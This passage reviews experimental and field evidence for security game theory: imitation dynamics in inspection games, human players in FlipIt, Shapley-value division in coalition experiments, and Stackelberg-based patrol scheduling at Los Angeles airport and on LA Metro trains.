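If attackers and defenders learn by imitation, alarm and attack rates should rise and fall in cycles, each following the other. Rauhut and Junker found swings like these only in their simulations. They simulated 1,000 potential thieves and 1,000 inspectors, who remembered everything that had happened to them and chose the better action. Theft and inspection rates swung widely around the equilibrium, and their averages came close to it. The swings shrank quickly once the simulated players made some random choices.

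Their human subjects couldn't have shown much of a loop, because they played only 15 rounds at each penalty and met new opponents every round. They also never learned how the rest of the population was doing, so they had nobody to imitate. Holt and Palfrey saw no clear trend over rounds, but they studied fixed pairs rather than a population. A proper test would follow a large group for hundreds of rounds, show players what others earned, and check whether attacks rise before alarms do and fall after them.

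It seems no one has tested an ESS on real attackers and defenders in the field, apart from Bashir and colleagues' loose comparison with incident reports.

### Playing FlipIt against a clock

In FlipIt, the best reply to a predictable opponent is to move straight after each of their moves. Nochenson and Grossklags (2013), in *A Behavioral Investigation of the FlipIt Game*, tested whether people find that reply. They recruited 310 people online to play six 20-second rounds, the first for practice, against an opponent that moved at regular intervals of between one and five seconds. The opponent was a computer, but the instructions left this out. Players gained 100 points for each second of control and lost 100 for each move.

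A player who timed this reply perfectly would control the resource for almost the whole round and finish about 2,000 points ahead. That was worth 30 cents, including the starting allowance, while a tie was worth 10. The highest payment in any round was 28 cents, and the average was 11. Over five rounds, participants earned an average bonus of 58 cents. Tying every round would have earned 50 cents and perfect timing about 150, so participants captured less than a tenth of the possible gain over tying.

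Information about the opponent helped surprisingly little. Participants who knew that the opponent moved at regular intervals, how often, and when it would first move earned about 1.4 cents more per round than those who knew none of this. Participants improved with practice, though older ones improved less than younger ones, and those who enjoy mental effort did slightly better. Basak, Cerny and colleagues (2018) studied such individual differences in *An Initial Study of Targeted Personality Models in the FlipIt Game*, hoping that defenders could tailor their strategies to different types of attacker.

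These results don't justify resetting passwords on a fixed schedule, even though the human attackers exploited it poorly. Participants had twenty seconds, which left little time to react, whereas a real intruder has weeks. An intruder can also automate the timing, and QFlip, the learning program by Oakley and Oprea, finds the reply that these participants mostly missed.

### Do groups divide gains by the Shapley value?

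John Nash, Rosemarie Nagel, Axel Ockenfels and Reinhard Selten tested how people divide the gains from cooperation in *The agencies method for coalition formation in experimental games* (2012). Groups of three played repeatedly, and some players were stronger, meaning the coalitions they could form were worth more. Players could hand their power to an agent, who divided the proceeds. In a single round, the strong player often chose a division close to the Shapley value. Over all rounds, though, payoffs were much more equal, and an equal split was the best prediction for about 80% of groups. Players tended to vote out agents who kept too much.

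The three sites with a shared perimeter would be a good way to run this test in a security setting. An equal split of their savings would charge them 0, 10 and 20, instead of the Shapley shares of 3.33, 8.33 and 18.33. Both divisions are in the core, so the sites could not force one rather than the other by threatening to leave. If the 2012 result carries over, the smallest site would pay less than its Shapley share and the largest would pay more.

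Nobody seems to have run this experiment with security costs, and no group of firms, police forces or countries appears to use the Shapley value to divide a real security bill. The value's only practical test in security has been ranking members of terrorist networks whose roles the analysts already knew.

### Patrols in service

Game theory has had its most visible practical success in patrol schedules. ARMOR went into service at Los Angeles airport in 2007, and IRIS and PROTECT followed. All three use a Stackelberg equilibrium, because attackers may watch a site before they choose a target.

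Dominance, evolutionary stability and the Shapley value could not have produced these schedules, because each agency acts alone against an attacker who adapts. PROTECT uses dominance only to shorten its list of patrols.

The Stackelberg model assumes that attackers weigh the odds sensibly. Kapadia, Unson and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral validation for a game-theoretic model of attacker strategic decisions*, asked 454 American adults whether they would attack in each of 24 scenarios. The answers were generally consistent with the game model. Participants attacked undefended targets more often when the expected gain was higher, and a low chance of success put them off more than a large reward attracted them. The study tested only the attacker's response to a given defence, and the participants were ordinary people who faced no penalty comparable to prison.

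PROTECT allows for attackers who sometimes pick the worse target, and Holt and Palfrey's results support that choice. Such mistakes also matter for dominated targets. In the patrol example with one unit and three targets, a perfectly rational attacker never hits C, which earns 3 instead of 5.1, but an attacker with λ = 0.7 would hit it about 10% of the time. If a guard saves 8 at A, 4 at B and 2 at C, then C is still the worst place to send the unit, because a visit there would prevent an average loss of only 0.2 per attack, compared with 1.8 at B and 3.6 at A. But if a successful attack on C were catastrophic for the defender, leaving C out of the calculation would be dangerous.

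A computer can also randomise defenders' schedules for them. *Security under Uncertainty* reports that human defenders have more trouble with attackers who adapt than with attackers who choose at random. A properly randomised schedule gives an adaptive attacker less to learn from.

It is much harder to establish whether the schedules prevent attacks. Even without ARMOR, an airport that could expect one attack every fifty years would have about an 82% chance of going ten years without one. The Coast Guard's evidence from Boston shows where the patrols went but not what attackers did.

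Fare dodging is common enough to allow a real test. Francesco Delle Fave and colleagues (2014) ran a controlled experiment on Los Angeles Metro trains. Officers followed either schedules from a Stackelberg model or schedules drawn uniformly at random, and they did better with the game-theoretic ones. The trial lasted only a few weeks, which is probably too short for passengers to learn the odds and change their habits. The result is therefore better evidence that the model sends officers to the right trains than that it deters fare dodging. A schedule that did deter it would eventually catch fewer people.
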